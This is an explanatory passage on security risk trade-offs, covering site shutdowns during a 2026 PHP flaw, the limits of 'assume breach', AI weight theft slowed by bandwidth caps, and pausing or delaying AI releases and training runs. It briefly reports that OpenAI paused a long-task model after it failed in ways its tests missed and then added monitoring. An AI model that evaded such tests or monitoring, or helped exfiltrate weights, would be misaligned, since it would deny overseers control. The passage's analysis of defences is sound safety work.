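A site owner can compare the certain cost of a shutdown with the expected cost of an attack. If a day offline costs a shop $20,000 and a break-in would cost $1,000,000, closing for the day is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. On October 21, nobody could have known that chance precisely, and owners had only a few hours to guess. A shop that had already prepared a simple copy of its site without PHP would have had an easier decision, because customers could still have read the opening hours and prices. If the copy cut the cost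 of the day to $5,000, switching to it would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.5%.

The expected wave of attacks did not come immediately. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare counted millions of attempts by October 22, and that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. However, according to Whittaker, Amazon had seen some exploitation before the public release, which suggests that a few skilled attackers had stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Later in the month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* still reported no large-scale attacks.

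In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. There were few break-ins, but that may be partly because so many owners had updated or closed their sites, so the outcome can't settle the question. Whittaker credits the months of secret preparation, but also thinks people were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. It would be fairer to judge the owners by what they knew on October 21. On that basis, a short shutdown was reasonable for a bank, but probably excessive for a site with nothing to steal and an update ready to install.

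### An excuse for weak prevention

The "assume breach" principle can become an excuse for neglecting prevention. A manager who has heard that attackers always get in may conclude that there is little point in installing updates, and after a break-in he can say that nobody could have prevented it.

The PHP flaws look like an example of neglect. Researchers had found the bugs in 2024, and Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew about them long before the public did. The bugs went unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit, as Whittaker explains, and not because the maintainers assumed a breach. If the maintainers had assumed that somebody would eventually find a way to exploit the bugs, they would have had more reason to fix them. Lack of money was probably part of the problem too, since Whittaker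 describes the foundation as badly underfunded.

The payments example shows how far the objection is right. If the cap on losses works perfectly, halving the chance of a theft saves the firm only $7,500 a year, so it shouldn't pay $20,000 a year for the extra prevention. If the cap fails one time in ten, the same prevention saves $21,750 a year and is just worth buying. A manager who wants to spend less on prevention should therefore have to show recent test results for the cap, including how long the firm took to stop the assistant in the last drill, because without them he is just accepting the risk.

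Detection also depends on prevention. A clerk who gets one alert a week can investigate it properly, but if weak defences let in 50 intruders a day, she will start closing the alerts unread.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Limiting the damage works badly when a single event causes the whole loss. If a thief copies an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changing every password in the company will not remove the thief's copy. If a dangerous pathogen escapes from a laboratory and begins to spread, switching off the experiment will not stop it. These cases have no equivalent of the cap in the payments example, so the only way to reduce the expected loss is to make the event less likely.

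One reply is to assume a breach at an earlier point, when the owner can still stop the theft. Stealing weights takes time because the files are large. A one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte a second, but more than 11 days if the owner limits the link to a megabyte a second. That limit gives staff a realistic chance of noticing the theft before it is complete. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. They don't help against an employee who carries a disk out of the building, so the owner needs a separate barrier for that.

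Other people can also limit harm after the developer has lost control. Someone who gets a pathogen's design from an AI model still has to make it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. Vaccines and early detection would reduce the deaths from an outbreak. However, the AI developer can't run or test these measures, or know whether they will be ready.

When neither reply is good enough, the remaining choice is to delay the release or decide against it. This applies especially to a model that anyone can download. Sinha and colleagues note that developers cannot repair such a model's flaws after release, because users keep the old copies. A company that offers the model only through its own servers can still withdraw it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after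 it failed in ways the company's tests had missed, then added monitoring and restored limited access.

The same company has also delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, attributes the delay to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model might reach the company's "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's plan to keep its largest planned run of this type of training on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run of a frontier model. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable,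 like those the nuclear and aviation industries prepare. OpenAI says it has not yet reached this aim.

A delay is useful only if the owner uses it to reduce the risk. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of irreversible damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million, and a three-month delay costs $60 million. If the delay halves the chance of damage, it reduces the expected loss by $50 million, which is less than the delay costs. If the owner uses the time to build better safeguards that cut the chance to 0.1%, the reduction is $90 million and the delay is worthwhile. When the damage includes many deaths, few people would accept a calculation in dollars, and the case for waiting is stronger.

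Declining to release the technology also deprives people of whatever good it would have done. A competitor may release something similar anyway, in which case the company has given up its sales without preventing the harm. That possibility is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but a weaker one for going ahead, because the competitor's release may come later, with better safeguards, or never, while the company's own release would make the harm possible at once.
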